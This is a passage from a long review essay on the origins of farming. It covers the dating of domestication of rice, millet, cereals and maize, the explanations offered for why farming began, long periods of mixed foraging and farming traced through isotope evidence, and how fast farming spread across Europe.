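Some of the late dates may reflect poor preservation more than a late start to farming. Farmers grow bananas, taro and manioc from cuttings, so these crops leave no ears of grain to examine and often no seeds. A yam planted in loosened soil grows larger without any genetic change. The New Guinea date therefore comes from old garden plots, the loss of mountain forest to grassland, and microscopic traces of crop plants. People could have tended these plants for a long time before they dug plots that archaeologists can recognise.

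The order of events also differed by region. Larson and colleagues note that people in the Americas domesticated crops thousands of years before animals, whereas people in Africa, Arabia and India domesticated animals first. By Fuller and colleagues' dates, people in Mesoamerica grew maize some 5,000 years before they settled in villages, while people in the Levant settled in hamlets before they grew crops.

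### The newest evidence from China

Estimated dates for early rice farming have recently become much earlier and less certain. *Rice's trajectory from wild to domesticated in East Asia* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that wild rice grew at Shangshan and Hehuashan, two sites near the lower Yangtze, at least 100,000 years ago. It also reports that people were gathering the rice by about 24,000 years ago, were cultivating it by about 13,000 years ago, and had domesticated it by about 11,000 years ago.

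The researchers relied on phytoliths, tiny grains of silica that form inside plants and outlast the rest of the plant. Some fan-shaped phytoliths from rice leaves have small facets like fish scales along one edge. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *From Wild to Domesticated* (2024), the team compared modern wild and domesticated rice, found more facets in domesticated plants, and set a threshold for telling them apart. This test is better than the older one, which used phytolith size, because *Bulliform Phytolith Size of Rice and Its Correlation With Hydrothermal Environment* found that phytolith sizes in wild and domesticated rice overlap.

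However, a leaf does not show whether the plant dropped its grain. Rice ears from the lower Yangtze were still mostly shattering more than 3,000 years after the date Zhang and colleagues give for domestication. Rice was also not yet the main grain at Shangshan. *Barnyard grasses were processed with rice around 10000 years ago* reports that barnyard grass was a major food there, alongside smaller amounts of acorn and water chestnut. It dates a full rice economy to only 6,500 to 6,000 years ago. *From Early Domesticated Rice of the Middle Yangtze Basin* dates the start of cultivation to 10,000 to 8,000 years ago and suggests that people in several parts of China, including the Huai valley and Shandong, may have begun to grow rice separately.

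The Chinese Academy of Sciences concludes that rice farming in East Asia and wheat farming in Southwest Asia began at the same time. Rice was slightly earlier if judged by its leaves, but thousands of years later than barley in the Levant if judged by non-shattering, the trait that keeps ripe grain on the plant. The early dates probably mark the start of a long involvement with rice and do not show that people already had an economy based on farming it.

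The newest evidence from northern China is ancient human DNA. *Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports DNA from seven people who lived between 11,000 and 7,300 years ago. Three came from Donghulin, a site near Beijing where excavators found 14 charred millet grains that look fully or partly domesticated. The other four came from Dengcaogouliang and Sitai, two early millet-farming sites to the north-west.

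The two people from Dengcaogouliang had almost the same ancestry as those from Donghulin, who lived up to 3,000 years earlier. At Sitai, 70 to 80 percent of the ancestry was local, and the rest resembled that of people in Mongolia and around Lake Baikal. The foragers' descendants had therefore taken up millet, with no sign that a farming people had moved in and replaced them. Evidence for the earliest period is limited, with only three people from one site representing almost 2,000 years. The millet grains were also dated only indirectly and may be younger than the layers in which they were found.

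Carbon in the skeletons shows that millet became an important food late. Millet contains more carbon-13 than most plants, so people who eat a lot of it have more carbon-13 in their bones. This signal was weak at Donghulin and strong at the two farming sites, which date to some 3,000 years after the oldest grains.

### A patchwork within the Fertile Crescent

Every list of farming's origins counts Southwest Asia as one, but its villages took up farming in different ways. In *Pathways to plant domestication in Southeast Anatolia*, Kabukcu, Asouti and colleagues (2021) found mainly almonds, pistachios, lentils and vetches in layers from about 9450 to 8950 BCE at Gusir Höyük, in south-eastern Turkey. Einkorn and emmer, still wild in form, appeared in layers from about 8550 to 8350 BCE. By then, villagers on the middle Euphrates had been using wild cereals heavily for centuries.

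The environment does not seem to explain this. Wild cereals were spreading across the region as the climate warmed, yet they are scarce at several early villages in south-eastern Turkey, even where excavators sampled thoroughly. The people of Gusir also lived beside water but rarely hunted waterbirds, and 99 percent of the bird bones found there came from partridges, which prefer dry hills. Kabukcu and colleagues conclude that each community followed its own tastes.

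They also argue that wheat changed faster in this area than the slow account of domestication allows, perhaps because cereals became important at feasts. This claim is weaker because it relies on grain measurements, and Gusir produced only seven complete wheat grains. Growing conditions can also alter grain size without genetic change, as may have happened with the barley from el-Hemmeh.

Farther east, domesticated emmer appeared suddenly at Chogha Golan after a long period of gathering, and the genetics of emmer suggest one reason why. Earlier genetic studies disagreed about which wild population was most closely related to the crop. One placed it in the Karacadağ hills of south-eastern Turkey and another in an area 250 kilometres west, while a third found the crop equally close to wild emmer from south-eastern Turkey and from the southern Levant.

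Civáň, Ivaničová and Brown (2013) argue in *Reticulated Origin of Domesticated Emmer Wheat* that family trees can mislead about a crop's origin. A tree gives each crop one line of descent, so the position of a crop with mixed ancestry depends on which genes are analysed. They used networks, which allow lines to merge, and found that domesticated emmer shares ancestry with wild emmer from every part of its range. For one stretch of DNA, wild emmer had 14 variants, only two of which occurred in south-eastern Turkey, Iraq or Iran.

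They propose that people collected wild emmer from a wide area west of the Euphrates and grew it in mixed stands, where the types crossed. Early farmers then carried the mixture north and east. If so, the emmer at Chogha Golan came from outside, though people there had long used wild plants themselves. Emmer mostly fertilises itself, so crosses would have been rare in any one year, and the mixing would have taken a long period of cultivation. The model also requires the wild emmer of Turkey and the Zagros to descend from plants that people brought there, which is a bold claim to base on modern samples.

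Barley has an even wider ancestry. The 2025 barley study compared 380 wild and 302 domesticated plants and found that all five wild populations had contributed to the crop. The southern Levant, the northern Levant and Central Asia each supplied 20 to 27 percent of the DNA segments it could trace, the Syrian Desert 16 percent, and northern Mesopotamia 13 percent. These shares depend on the assumption that wild barley grows today roughly where it grew when cultivation began. Of the two mutations that stop the ear from shattering, the BTR1 mutation has its closest wild relatives in the southern Levant and the BTR2 mutation in the northern Levant. In *Barley domestication*, Allaby (2015) had already concluded from earlier data that barley "did not come from any one place".

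The local beginnings did not stay separate. The 2025 study also sequenced 23 grains between 6,000 and 2,000 years old. All of them carried the BTR1 mutation, and they descended from a widespread crop population rather than from the wild barley growing nearby. *Early agricultural pathways* describes other beginnings that died out, involving many more species than the eight crops textbooks usually name. It also finds that domestication was under way outside the proposed core area earlier than within it.

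### One event or a threshold?

The start dates in the table range from about 9500 BCE to 3000 BCE or later, a spread of roughly 7,000 years even without the earlier date for rice. Larson and colleagues identify two main periods of domestication, from 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and from 7,000 to 4,000 years ago, and place most of the plants and animals on their chart in the later one. A graph of world output, like the one Hanson used, adds together regions that started farming thousands of years apart, so it shows a smoother rise than some of them may have experienced.

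Farming began in all nine known regions within roughly the last 12,000 years, or 4 percent of our species' history. If each region had been equally likely to start in any year, independently of the others, the chance of all nine starting in that period would be 0.04 to the ninth power, or about one in four trillion.

That figure exaggerates the puzzle. People reached the Americas perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 years ago, so farming there could not have started much earlier than it did. People had lived in Southwest Asia, China and New Guinea for about 50,000 years. If we count only the four starts in those regions, treating the Yangtze and northern China as separate, the chance is 0.24 to the fourth power, or about one in 300. This still calls for an explanation, and the usual one is that some obstacle disappeared everywhere at about the same time.

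### The climate argument

The best-known candidate is the ice-age climate. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) proposed that farming could not have worked in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended around 9700 BCE. They proposed that it was bound to take over eventually in most places in the Holocene, the warm epoch since then.

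They give three reasons why the last ice age was hostile to crops. The climate was dry. The air held less carbon dioxide, about 190 parts per million at the coldest point compared with about 260 early in the Holocene, and most plants grow more slowly with less of it. The climate also varied greatly over short periods, so what people learned about growing a particular plant in a particular place would have repeatedly gone out of date.

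The third reason is strongest if domestication was slow. At the rates Allaby and colleagues estimated, a cereal had to stay worth growing in the same region for about 1,500 years. In the later part of the last ice age, most warm spells lasted between a few centuries and about 2,000 years. But if people could domesticate wheat within a century, they had many opportunities before the Holocene, and climate variability alone would not explain why they took none.

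Some evidence suggests that "impossible" is too strong a word. Some researchers think people cultivated cereals at Ohalo II in the middle of the ice age. UC Davis' *Cold Planet Stopped Agriculture From Developing*, a summary for general readers, describes farming as still out of the question 13,000 years ago, but Zhang and colleagues date the start of rice cultivation to that time. Neither case strictly refutes the claim that farming was impossible, because tending a few plants is not agriculture. Low carbon dioxide also can't be a general explanation for why farming didn't begin earlier, because maize, sorghum and the millets use a form of photosynthesis that copes well with it.

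Timing is a larger problem, because the climate steadied worldwide at about the same time, yet people in eastern North America began to cultivate plants more than 6,000 years later. Richerson and colleagues answer that a steady climate only made farming possible, and that the slow pace of invention determined when it began in each region. This is reasonable, but it makes the "mandatory" half of their claim very hard to test, because any region without farming can be described as not having developed it yet. When Europeans arrived, foragers in California were still living on some of the world's best farmland without growing food crops on most of it.

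Cultivation began as the local climate improved in some regions and as it worsened in others. Fuller and colleagues (2014) link the beginnings of maize and Chinese millet to improving conditions. In the Sahel and southern India, cultivation began shortly after the land became drier. A good climate could have encouraged people to experiment with plants, and a bad one could have forced them to, so a link with climate in each region does not establish a single cause.

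Matranga (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, also treats climate as the trigger but focuses on seasonality. He argues that seasonal differences grew at the end of the ice age, so foragers settled down to store food for the lean months, and storage and settled life then led to farming. This would help explain why people took up farming even though the first farmers seem to have eaten less well than foragers. The argument fits the Levant, where settled life came early, but not Mesoamerica as well, since villages there appeared thousands of years after the first crops.

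### Population and accumulated knowledge

Another explanation is that people ran short of wild food. Farming feeds more people per hectare but usually takes more work, so foragers would have had reason to avoid it until there were too many of them to live on wild food. Fuller and colleagues report that researchers often give this explanation for places where foragers were already settled, such as the Yangtze valley and the Ñanchoc valley in Peru. For mobile groups, researchers more often suggest that people grew plants to insure against bad seasons.

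The problem with population pressure as an explanation for farming is that it should have arisen much earlier. A population growing by 1 percent a year becomes a thousand times larger in about 700 years, and one growing by 0.1 percent does so in about 7,000. Both periods are short compared with 50,000 years, so foragers should have filled good land many times over. Richerson and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that shortage was normal and cannot explain why farming began when it did. A defender of population pressure could reply that the unstable ice-age climate kept cutting populations back, but climate would then again be much of the explanation.

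A third possibility is that people first needed to accumulate enough knowledge and equipment. In *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) connect this accumulation to population through the same feedback between population size and ideas that Kremer used, and add that small isolated groups can lose skills they once had. If this feedback determined when farming began, the break was a product of the human economy's own growth, whereas if climate determined the timing, much of the break came from outside the economy.

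Some of the necessary knowledge was old, since the people of Ohalo II were already harvesting wild cereals. But an earlier warm period suggests that a favourable climate was not enough by itself. From about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, the world was as warm as it is now, carbon dioxide levels were similar to those of the early Holocene, and people of our species lived in Africa and the Levant, yet there is no sign that any of them farmed. They may have been too few, or have lacked tools and skills that later foragers had.

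Knowledge alone does not easily explain when farming began in the Americas. The population there had been cut off from the rest of humanity for thousands of years by the time the ice age ended, yet people in Ecuador had domesticated squash by about 9000 BCE, within a few centuries of the first cultivation on the Euphrates. The two populations could have reached the same level of skill at the same time by chance, but the change in climate affected both at once, so it better explains the earliest starts. It cannot explain why farming began 6,000 years later in other regions. *Unravelling domestication*, the introduction to a set of recent studies, concludes that no single cause fits places as different as tropical forests, deserts and high mountains.

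## How long did people live on a mix of wild and farmed food?

In most regions where farming began, people grew crops for thousands of years before they lived on them. In *Low-Level Food Production* (2001), the archaeologist Bruce Smith named this way of life low-level food production, a lasting economy that uses some cultivated or domesticated food but depends mostly on wild food. He objected to colleagues who sorted every society into foragers or farmers and assumed that anyone in between was passing quickly from one to the other. He placed domestication well inside this middle ground, because some groups managed plants that stayed wild, while others had fully domesticated crops that supplied only a little of their food.

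The line where agriculture begins is arbitrary. Smith considers putting it at 40, 50 or 60 percent of calories from domesticated species, then describes a people whom none of these thresholds clearly classifies. The Nuaulu, about 600 people on the Indonesian island of Seram, got 40 percent of their calories from wild plants and animals, 30 percent from domesticated crops, and 30 percent from groves of sago palm that they tended but had not clearly domesticated. Whether they count as farmers or as foragers with gardens depends on whether the groves count as domesticated.

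### How archaeologists estimate a diet

Counts of plant remains are a poor guide to how much of each food people ate. At Baligang in central China, people were eating domesticated rice by about 6700 BCE. *From Early Domesticated Rice of the Middle Yangtze Basin to Millet* reports that the rice survives mostly as processing waste, while the acorns survive as burnt pieces of nut. A few baskets of threshed rice could leave thousands of scraps, so a simple count would overstate how much rice people ate.

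Animal bones have the opposite bias, since they are sturdy and give no evidence about plants. *Altiplano agricultural origins was a process of economic resilience, not hardship* (Flores-Blanco, Hall and colleagues, 2025) covers two early farming sites near Lake Titicaca, high in the Andes. At one, Kaillachuro, 93 percent of the bones that could be assigned to an animal group came from hoofed animals such as llamas and deer. Yet the chemistry of the human skeletons suggests meat made up only about 8 percent of the diet.

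That chemistry is the most direct evidence of what people ate. Maize raises the level of carbon-13 in human bones just as millet does. Laboratories express that level as a deviation from a standard, in parts per thousand. In collagen, the main protein in bone, the value is near −21.5 for a person who eats no maize or millet and near −7.5 for one who eats nothing else, which gives a rough rule:

share of maize or millet = (value + 21.5) / 14

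A value of −14.5 therefore means about half. The end points shift a little with climate and place. Collagen also takes most of its carbon from dietary protein, so a hunter who ate plenty of meat and a little starchy maize may look as if he had eaten no maize. Nitrogen-15, which increases by roughly 3 to 6 parts per thousand with each step up the food chain, helps distinguish people who ate a lot of meat or fish from those who ate mostly plants.

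Neither element distinguishes wild barley from domesticated barley, so although the method works well for Mexico and northern China, it can't show when people in the Levant came to depend on their crops.

### Maize

Maize descends from a wild grass of south-western Mexico, and genetic data suggest that people there had begun to domesticate it by about 9,000 years ago. *Early isotopic evidence for maize as a staple grain in the Americas* (Kennett, Prufer and colleagues, 2020) reports carbon isotope measurements from 52 dated skeletons found in two rock-shelters in Belize. The skeletons of people who died before about 2750 BCE show no clear sign of maize. Between 2750 and 2050 BCE, maize made up about 30 percent of some people's diets. After 2050 BCE it made up more than 70 percent, much the same as among later farmers in the region.

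Maize thus took about 5,000 years to go from early domestication to staple, but only about 700 to go from the first clear trace in these bones to staple. Some of the long wait reflects the time the crop took to reach Belize. *Nutritional adaptations to early maize cultivation* (Neff, Busquets-Vass and colleagues, 2026) dates established cultivation in Mesoamerica to about 5550 BCE, and counting from then would cut the wait to about 3,500 years. The population also changed through migration, as *South-to-north migration preceded the advent of intensive farming in the Maya region* reports, so the skeletons do not record a single community gradually adopting maize.

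Early maize was also a poor food source. The oldest surviving cobs, from a cave in Oaxaca, are about 6,200 years old and only a few centimetres long. People had little reason to give up other foods for maize until generations of growers had produced larger cobs.

Neff and colleagues measured individual amino acids, the building blocks of protein, in 39 skeletons. Before about 1050 BCE, people got an average of 23 percent of their protein from maize or from animals that had eaten it, with a range from 11 to 54 percent. Afterwards the average was 80 percent. This shift seems to come a thousand years later than the one Kennett and colleagues found, but the two studies measure different things. A person can eat a lot of maize and still get most of their protein from game and beans. Neff's team also divided the skeletons at a single date, and diets varied widely in the centuries just before it.

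Their more striking claim is that people were eating maize-fed animals by about 4150 BCE, some 2,000 years before they relied on maize. Maize is low in lysine, an amino acid that people must get from food, and the team calculates that an adult would need more than six kilograms of dry maize a day to get enough. They infer that much of the maize-derived lysine in the bones came through animals. But the calculation assumes far less lysine in maize than ordinary food tables, which give about 2.6 grams per kilogram. At that level, an adult who needs two grams a day would get it from less than one kilogram of maize. People may well have eaten animals that fed in their plots, but maize eaten directly could explain much of the lysine.

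A dry valley in north-eastern Mexico shows a similar pattern, though there are no skeletons to measure the change in diet. People in Tamaulipas had domesticated plants by about 4200 BCE, but villages that depended on farming appeared only between about 1650 and 1050 BCE. *Informal Planting of Squashes and Gourds by Rural Farmers in Southwestern Tamaulipas* (2010) suggests how people may have grown plants in the interval. Farmers there today drop squash and gourd seeds in casual spots, often kilometres from home, while out on other seasonal work. Foragers on a regular round could have done the same without settling down or clearing a field.

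### Rice, millet and pigs in China

Tianluoshan, a waterlogged village near the mouth of the Yangtze, preserved an unusually wide range of plant foods. In a 2009 paper on its rice, Fuller and colleagues reported that rice rose from 8 to 24 percent of all plant remains between about 4950 and 4650 BCE. The rest included large amounts of acorns, water chestnuts and foxnuts, the starchy seeds of a water lily. If the odds that a given plant remain was rice had kept growing at the same rate, rice would have reached half of the remains by about 4400 BCE. That falls within the range of 4500 to 4000 BCE that *Barnyard grasses were processed with rice around 10000 years ago* gives for a full rice economy. However, this projection rests on only two data points, and rice's share of plant remains isn't the same as its share of meals.

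Residues in the village's cooking pots do not show how much rice people ate. *Molecular and isotopic evidence for the processing of starchy plants* finds that rice could be a major ingredient, but that acorns, foxnuts and water chestnuts could have left similar traces. *Neolithic cultivation of water chestnuts (Trapa L.) at Tianluoshan* argues that people there were already cultivating one of these "wild" foods, water chestnuts, by about 5000 BCE. If that is right, the villagers grew more of their food than the rice alone suggests, and farmed and gathered food are as hard to separate here as they are for the Nuaulu.

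The meat supply changed even more slowly. Between 3300 and 2300 BCE, the Liangzhu people of the same region grew rice on a large scale and built a walled city with dams and canals. Yet at Jiangzhuang, a Liangzhu-period settlement, *Herding or Hunting?* reports more bones from wild animals than from domesticated ones. Deer were the most common, and people kept pigs only on a small scale. The residents could have been full farmers of crops while still being low-level food producers for meat.

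Before 4000 BCE, neighbouring communities in northern China could eat very different amounts of millet. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* (Stevens, Zhuang and Fuller, 2024) dates the domestication of the two Chinese millets to between 8300 and 4300 BCE, and finds that most people ate large amounts of millet after 4000 BCE. Two villages occupied between 5000 and 4000 BCE, Gouwan and Banpo, have average carbon values of −14.4 and −14.8, which the rule above converts to a diet of about half millet. The figure for Xiaojingshan, an earlier site in Shandong, is about a quarter. But values from two early villages in Inner Mongolia, also from before the millets were fully domesticated, suggest more than two-thirds.

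The Inner Mongolian figure is not necessarily evidence of farming. Stevens and colleagues note that at another early site in the same broad region, gathered plants often outnumber millet, and some of those plants also raise the carbon signal in bones. People who lived largely on wild greens and seeds may therefore have had a carbon signal like that of millet farmers.

The diets of pigs and dogs also indicate when grain became plentiful. Pigs in the Yellow River valley became smaller between 6500 and 5500 BCE, a sign that people were managing them, but most still foraged for wild plants. After about 4500 BCE, nearly all ate a lot of millet. Dogs' diets changed earlier. About half the dogs at two early sites ate millet, and a thousand years later all of them did. The pigs are better evidence that millet had become a mainstay, because dogs probably lived on leftovers, while a household that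 feeds grain to pigs has grain to spare.

Permanent villages also came first, becoming common between 6500 and 5500 BCE, more than a thousand years before diets were consistently heavy in millet. Stevens and colleagues think that people came to rely on millet as the plant improved. They estimate that domestication raised yields by 1,180 percent for foxtail millet and 546 percent for broomcorn millet, though they had to use some figures from rice. About half of the growth in grain width came after 4000 BCE. Millet could therefore have gone from providing little food for a day's work to providing plenty without anyone deciding to take up farming.

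### Where farming changed diets very little

Human remains from Lake Titicaca show little change in diet as farming arrived. Flores-Blanco and colleagues compared 16 people who lived between about 3350 and 1050 BCE, when potatoes, quinoa and herded llamas were coming into use, with 20 foragers from between about 7050 and 4550 BCE. Plants supplied about 84 percent of the diet in both groups. The average nitrogen isotope values, 9.0 and 9.4, were too close to distinguish, as were the carbon values. The team had expected people to eat less meat as the population became denser, but found no sign of this.

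The study's model gave an uncertainty range of 72 to 92 percent for the farmers' plant share, and other reasonable settings put the average as high as 97 percent. More than a thousand years also separate the two groups. Even so, the raw values, which don't depend on the model, barely differ between them. Wild and domesticated potatoes leave the same signal, so the study can't show when domesticated plants became the larger part of the 84 percent. It does show that people could swap wild plants for domesticated ones without changing the broad makeup of their diet.

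In eastern North America, where people had grown native seed plants since about 3000 BCE, the Hopewell communities built large earthworks about two thousand years ago. They grew maize and at least seven native seed crops, four of them domesticated. A 1985 essay classed them as complex hunter-gatherers, which Smith cites as an example of how scholars left no category between foragers and farmers. Maize leaves a strong carbon signal in the region's skeletons only after about 900 CE. The native seeds leave no distinctive carbon signal, so nobody can tell from bones how much they contributed to the diet before then.

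Molino Casarotto, a lakeside settlement in northern Italy, is odder because farmers had already settled the region. People lived there between 4680 and 4440 BCE. *Reassessing neolithic subsistence in Northern Italy* (Breglia, Prillo and colleagues, 2025) reports 868 charred pieces of water chestnut from the site's sieved soil, but only nine cereal remains and six of peas, lentils and vetch. Earlier excavators had found mostly red deer and wild boar among the animal bones. Nearly all the water-chestnut pieces are shell fragments, and one nut can leave several, so the counts exaggerate how much more water chestnut than crops there was. But the team also checked 17 soil samples for microscopic traces of cereal chaff and found none, which suggests that the little grain on site arrived already cleaned.

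All the main crops had been present in northern Italy since the first farmers arrived. The people of Molino Casarotto could probably have grown them, and may have done so elsewhere if the lakeside was a seasonal camp. *Barley (Hordeum vulgare) in the Okhotsk culture* describes a later case, from the fifth to tenth centuries CE, in which coastal people in northern Japan grew barley to supplement foraging and animal keeping. In both places, fully domesticated crops were available, but people treated them as a minor source of food.

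### Sheep at Aşıklı Höyük

Herding could take over much faster. Aşıklı Höyük is a mound in central Turkey where people lived for about a thousand years from around 8400 BCE. In *A forager–herder trade-off*, Mary Stiner, Hijlke Buitenhuis and colleagues (2014) found that its residents at first ate a wide range of large and small wild animals. Within a few centuries, they ate mainly sheep, with some goats. Sheep and goats together rose from less than half of the animal bones to the great majority.

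Layers of dung between the houses show that people kept animals inside the settlement by 8200 BCE, and the ages at which the sheep died point to deliberate culling. In a later paper, Stiner's team argued that the villagers first caught wild lambs and kids and raised them for a few months before slaughter, and later kept larger herds that bred in captivity.

People here may have switched to farmed meat faster than to farmed plants because their herd grew. A flock that people protect and cull carefully can double within several years, and its owners can slaughter a penned sheep whenever they want meat. Early wheat fields gave no comparable jump in yield. The bones are evidence only about meat, so they do not show that the whole diet changed as fast. Even a well-excavated village may not represent its region.

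### Giving farming up

Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued in *Did Neolithic farming fail?* (2012) that people in Britain largely stopped growing cereals. They gathered radiocarbon dates taken directly from cereal grains and hazelnut shells. Cereals appeared when farming reached Britain around 4000 BCE but became scarce after about 3300 BCE, while people went on gathering hazelnuts. On this account, Britons lived mainly on their herds and wild plants until cereal growing recovered around 1500 BCE, a period that includes the building of Stonehenge. Stevens and Fuller attributed the decline to a worsening climate and found that the population fell at about the same time.

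Rosie Bishop replied in 2015 that the Scottish evidence does not fit a general collapse, since people there, above all in the northern islands, went on growing barley through the late Neolithic. Comparing grain with hazelnut shells is also misleading, because people threw shells on the fire as rubbish, whereas grain burned only by accident. Archaeologists also have few houses of the period to sample in southern Britain. Stevens and Fuller answered that the decline over much of the mainland was still real. Cereal growing probably declined in some areas and not others. In both accounts people kept their cattle and pigs, so they did not return to foraging.

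Farming lost ground in parts of Scandinavia, but few people there seem to have given it up. Farmers had settled southern Sweden by about 4000 BCE, yet from roughly 3400 BCE people of the Pitted Ware culture lived along the coasts and on the Baltic islands by fishing and hunting seals. Ancient DNA from the island of Gotland has shown that they descended mainly from earlier foragers. Archaeologists had once thought they were farmers who had returned to fishing and hunting.

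In northern China, Stevens and colleagues suspect that some communities began to cultivate millet and then stopped. They mention the Dadiwan culture in the west as a possible case. Very few dated sites are known from parts of the region between about 5400 and 4500 BCE. The evidence is mostly a lack of finds, which poor preservation or limited excavation could also explain.

### Why grow food that costs more work?

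Slow adoption makes sense if early farming produced less food per hour of work than foraging. In a 2011 study, the economist Samuel Bowles compared the calories people got per hour of work, including processing, from 15 cultivated crops and from wild foods in five foraging populations. *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution* (Bowles and Choi 2016) also reports the result. The crops returned 63 percent as many calories per hour as the wild foods, or 58 to 59 percent after allowing for storage losses, delay and risk.

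Farming needed less land than foraging. By one estimate, one hectare of early European wheat could supply more than two-thirds of the yearly calories of a family of five, while foragers used about 60 square kilometres per family. But land was plentiful when farming began, and people with enough land and game had little reason to save land.

Bowles and the economist Jung-Kyoo Choi therefore looked for an advantage other than food. Foragers commonly share large kills and let any member of the group gather anywhere in its territory. A family that plants a field under those rules may have to give away the harvest, so farming needed private property. They list foragers in southern Africa, Malaysia and Venezuela who made such claims on their neighbours' crops or animals. In their model, published in two versions in 2013 and 2019, settled foragers with houses and rich fishing or gathering spots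 first come to respect one another's possessions. Crops and herds are easier to own than wandering game, so farming then reduces quarrels, and groups may adopt it even though it yields less food per hour of work.

The model has two stable states, foraging with sharing and farming with ownership, and societies rarely move between them. It explains well why few societies invented farming on their own, but it is less helpful for explaining the long period when people lived on both wild and farmed food. People in Mesoamerica grew maize for thousands of years before they lived in villages, and we hardly need a theory of property to explain why someone would plant squash beside a trail.

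Critics can also question the comparison of hourly returns. Many of the crop figures come from twentieth-century growers of maize, millet, sorghum and rice in Africa, Asia and Latin America, who used fully domesticated plants. The first cultivators had only wild or barely changed plants, so the gap between foraging and cultivation was probably wider for them. But average returns are a poor guide to how best to spend the next hour. Suppose a forager gets 1,500 calories in each of the first four hours of the day but only 600 in the fifth, because the good patches nearby are exhausted. The fifth hour is then better spent in a garden that returns 900 calories, even though gardening yields far less per hour than foraging does on average.

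*Spread of the cycles* builds on this reasoning. Returns from foraging fall as population density rises, while returns from farming stay roughly constant as long as there is spare land. Above some density, people add a little farming, and they drop it again if the population falls or wild food recovers. This explains both why people mixed wild and farmed food and why they sometimes gave up farming. Seasons also matter, because stored grain is worth more in a hungry month than its yearly average of calories suggests.

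Bowles and Choi reply with burial evidence that the population of the Levant had been flat or falling for almost eight centuries before farming began, which is hard to reconcile with any theory based on crowding. They also argue that if people simply balanced foraging against farming, most societies should have mixed economies, whereas recorded societies tend to rely mostly on one or the other. Smith describes the survey behind that impression, in which very few of 200 societies from a standard ethnographic collection drew between 5 and 45 percent of their living from agriculture.

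*Let's go fishing*, which used a much larger sample of 1,290 societies, classed about a quarter of them as mixed economies and found fishing in all the mixed types. Recent societies are a poor guide to the early Neolithic, since farmers had by then spent millennia taking over land where mixed economies could have lasted. The Mexican and Chinese evidence is a better guide, and it favours a long period in which people ate both wild and farmed food.

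### Three thousand years of part-time farming?

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow popularised the idea that farming began slowly in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They argued that people in the Fertile Crescent cultivated cereals for some 3,000 years before domestication was complete, although experiments suggested that the process could have taken a couple of centuries. They took the delay as a sign that communities chose what the book calls "play farming", growing some crops while avoiding the labour and dependence of living on them.

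The intervals below are rough and use the dates given so far. The one for the Levant depends on the disputed date of first cultivation.

| Region and food | First grown or kept | Main source of food | Interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Levant, cereals and pulses | About 9500 BCE | About 8000 BCE | 1,500 |
| Aşıklı Höyük, sheep and goats (meat only) | About 8400 BCE | By about 7500 BCE | Under 1,000 |
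| Northern China, millets | By 8300 BCE | After 4000 BCE | About 4,300 |
| Lower Yangtze, rice | 8000–6000 BCE, or about 11,000 | 4500–4000 BCE | 1,500–4,000, or up to 7,000 |
| Belize, maize | About 5550 BCE in the wider region | About 2050 BCE | 3,500 |
| Tamaulipas, squash and other crops | By 4200 BCE | 1650–1050 BCE | 2,500–3,200 |
| Eastern North America, seeds, then maize | About 3000 BCE | About 900 CE | 3,900 |

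Three thousand years is a fair estimate of how long people in much of the world lived on a mix of wild and farmed food. It fits worst in the Fertile Crescent, the region Graeber and Wengrow had in mind. Their figure is the time wheat and barley took to become non-shattering across the region, but villagers could depend on a barley crop when only part of it had changed. In the northern Levant, they seem to have been living from their crops long before the last shattering ears disappeared.

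Whether people limited their farming on purpose is harder to test. Where the crop was poor, as early maize and millet were, low returns explain the delay without assuming that people wanted to stay free. The better evidence for choice comes from people who had good crops available and still lived mostly on other things, such as the barley growers of northern Japan and perhaps the residents of Molino Casarotto. But both groups lived beside water rich in wild food, so they may have relied on it because it was easier to get.

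## How fast did farming spread, and was its arrival sudden in any one place?

People who domesticated their own crops usually lived on a mix of wild and farmed food for thousands of years. Most Europeans never went through that stage, because farming reached them from Southwest Asia with wheat, barley, sheep and cattle already domesticated. Europe also has more radiocarbon dates for early farming than any other continent, so it is the best place to compare how long farming took to cross a continent with how long it took to change the way people lived in a single valley.

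### A kilometre a year

The archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza made the first careful measurement of how fast farming spread in 1971. They collected radiocarbon dates from 53 early farming sites across Europe and measured each site's distance from a presumed starting point in the Near East. Whether they started from Jericho, any of three other early villages or the midpoint of all four, the dates became younger with distance at a rate of about 1 km a year.

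*Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) repeated the estimate with 735 sites and got a range of 0.6 to 1.3 km a year. Much of that range comes from scatter in the dates. Because the sites don't fall exactly on a line, predicting distance from date gives 0.71 km a year, while predicting date from distance gives 1.04. Measuring distance around the Mediterranean instead of straight across it raised both figures by nearly a fifth. According to *The Diffusion of Humans and Cultures in the Course of the Spread of Farming* (2017), nobody has substantially refined the original estimate since.

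Estimates of how long farming took to spread depend on the starting point. Pinhasi and colleagues give more than 3,000 years, or about 100 generations, for it to reach north-west Europe. *Inference for Population Dynamics in the Neolithic Period* (Baggaley, Boys and colleagues, 2012) gives more than 4,000 years from its origin in the Near East. The European part of the spread alone gives the same speed, about 1 km a year. Farmers were in Greece by about 6400 BCE and in Britain, some 2,400 km away, by about 4000 BCE.

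Pinhasi's team concluded that farming advanced at an essentially regular speed. The correlation between distance and date, a little above 0.8, supports this less strongly than it may seem to, because distance accounts for only about two-thirds of the variation in the dates. An advance that alternated between rapid movement and long pauses could produce much the same fitted line. If farmers crossed 1,000 km in 200 years and then stayed put for 800, their average speed would still be 1 km a year.

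The dates have other weaknesses. In *Multiple Sources of the European Neolithic*, Davison, Dolukhanov and colleagues found that at well-explored sites with dozens of dates each, the dates typically scattered by about 160 years, far more than the laboratory errors suggest. The oldest excavated farm in a district may also be younger than the first farm there. In north-eastern Europe, archaeologists use "Neolithic" for people who made pottery but still lived by foraging, so those sites are evidence for the spread of pottery, not farming. The correlation there falls to about 0.5.

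### The wave of advance

Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza explained the steady average rate with the wave of advance, a model from population biology. In the model, farmers on the edge of the settled area have many children, some of whom move a short distance in any direction and have many children in turn, so farming can spread to the Atlantic without anyone intending to go there.

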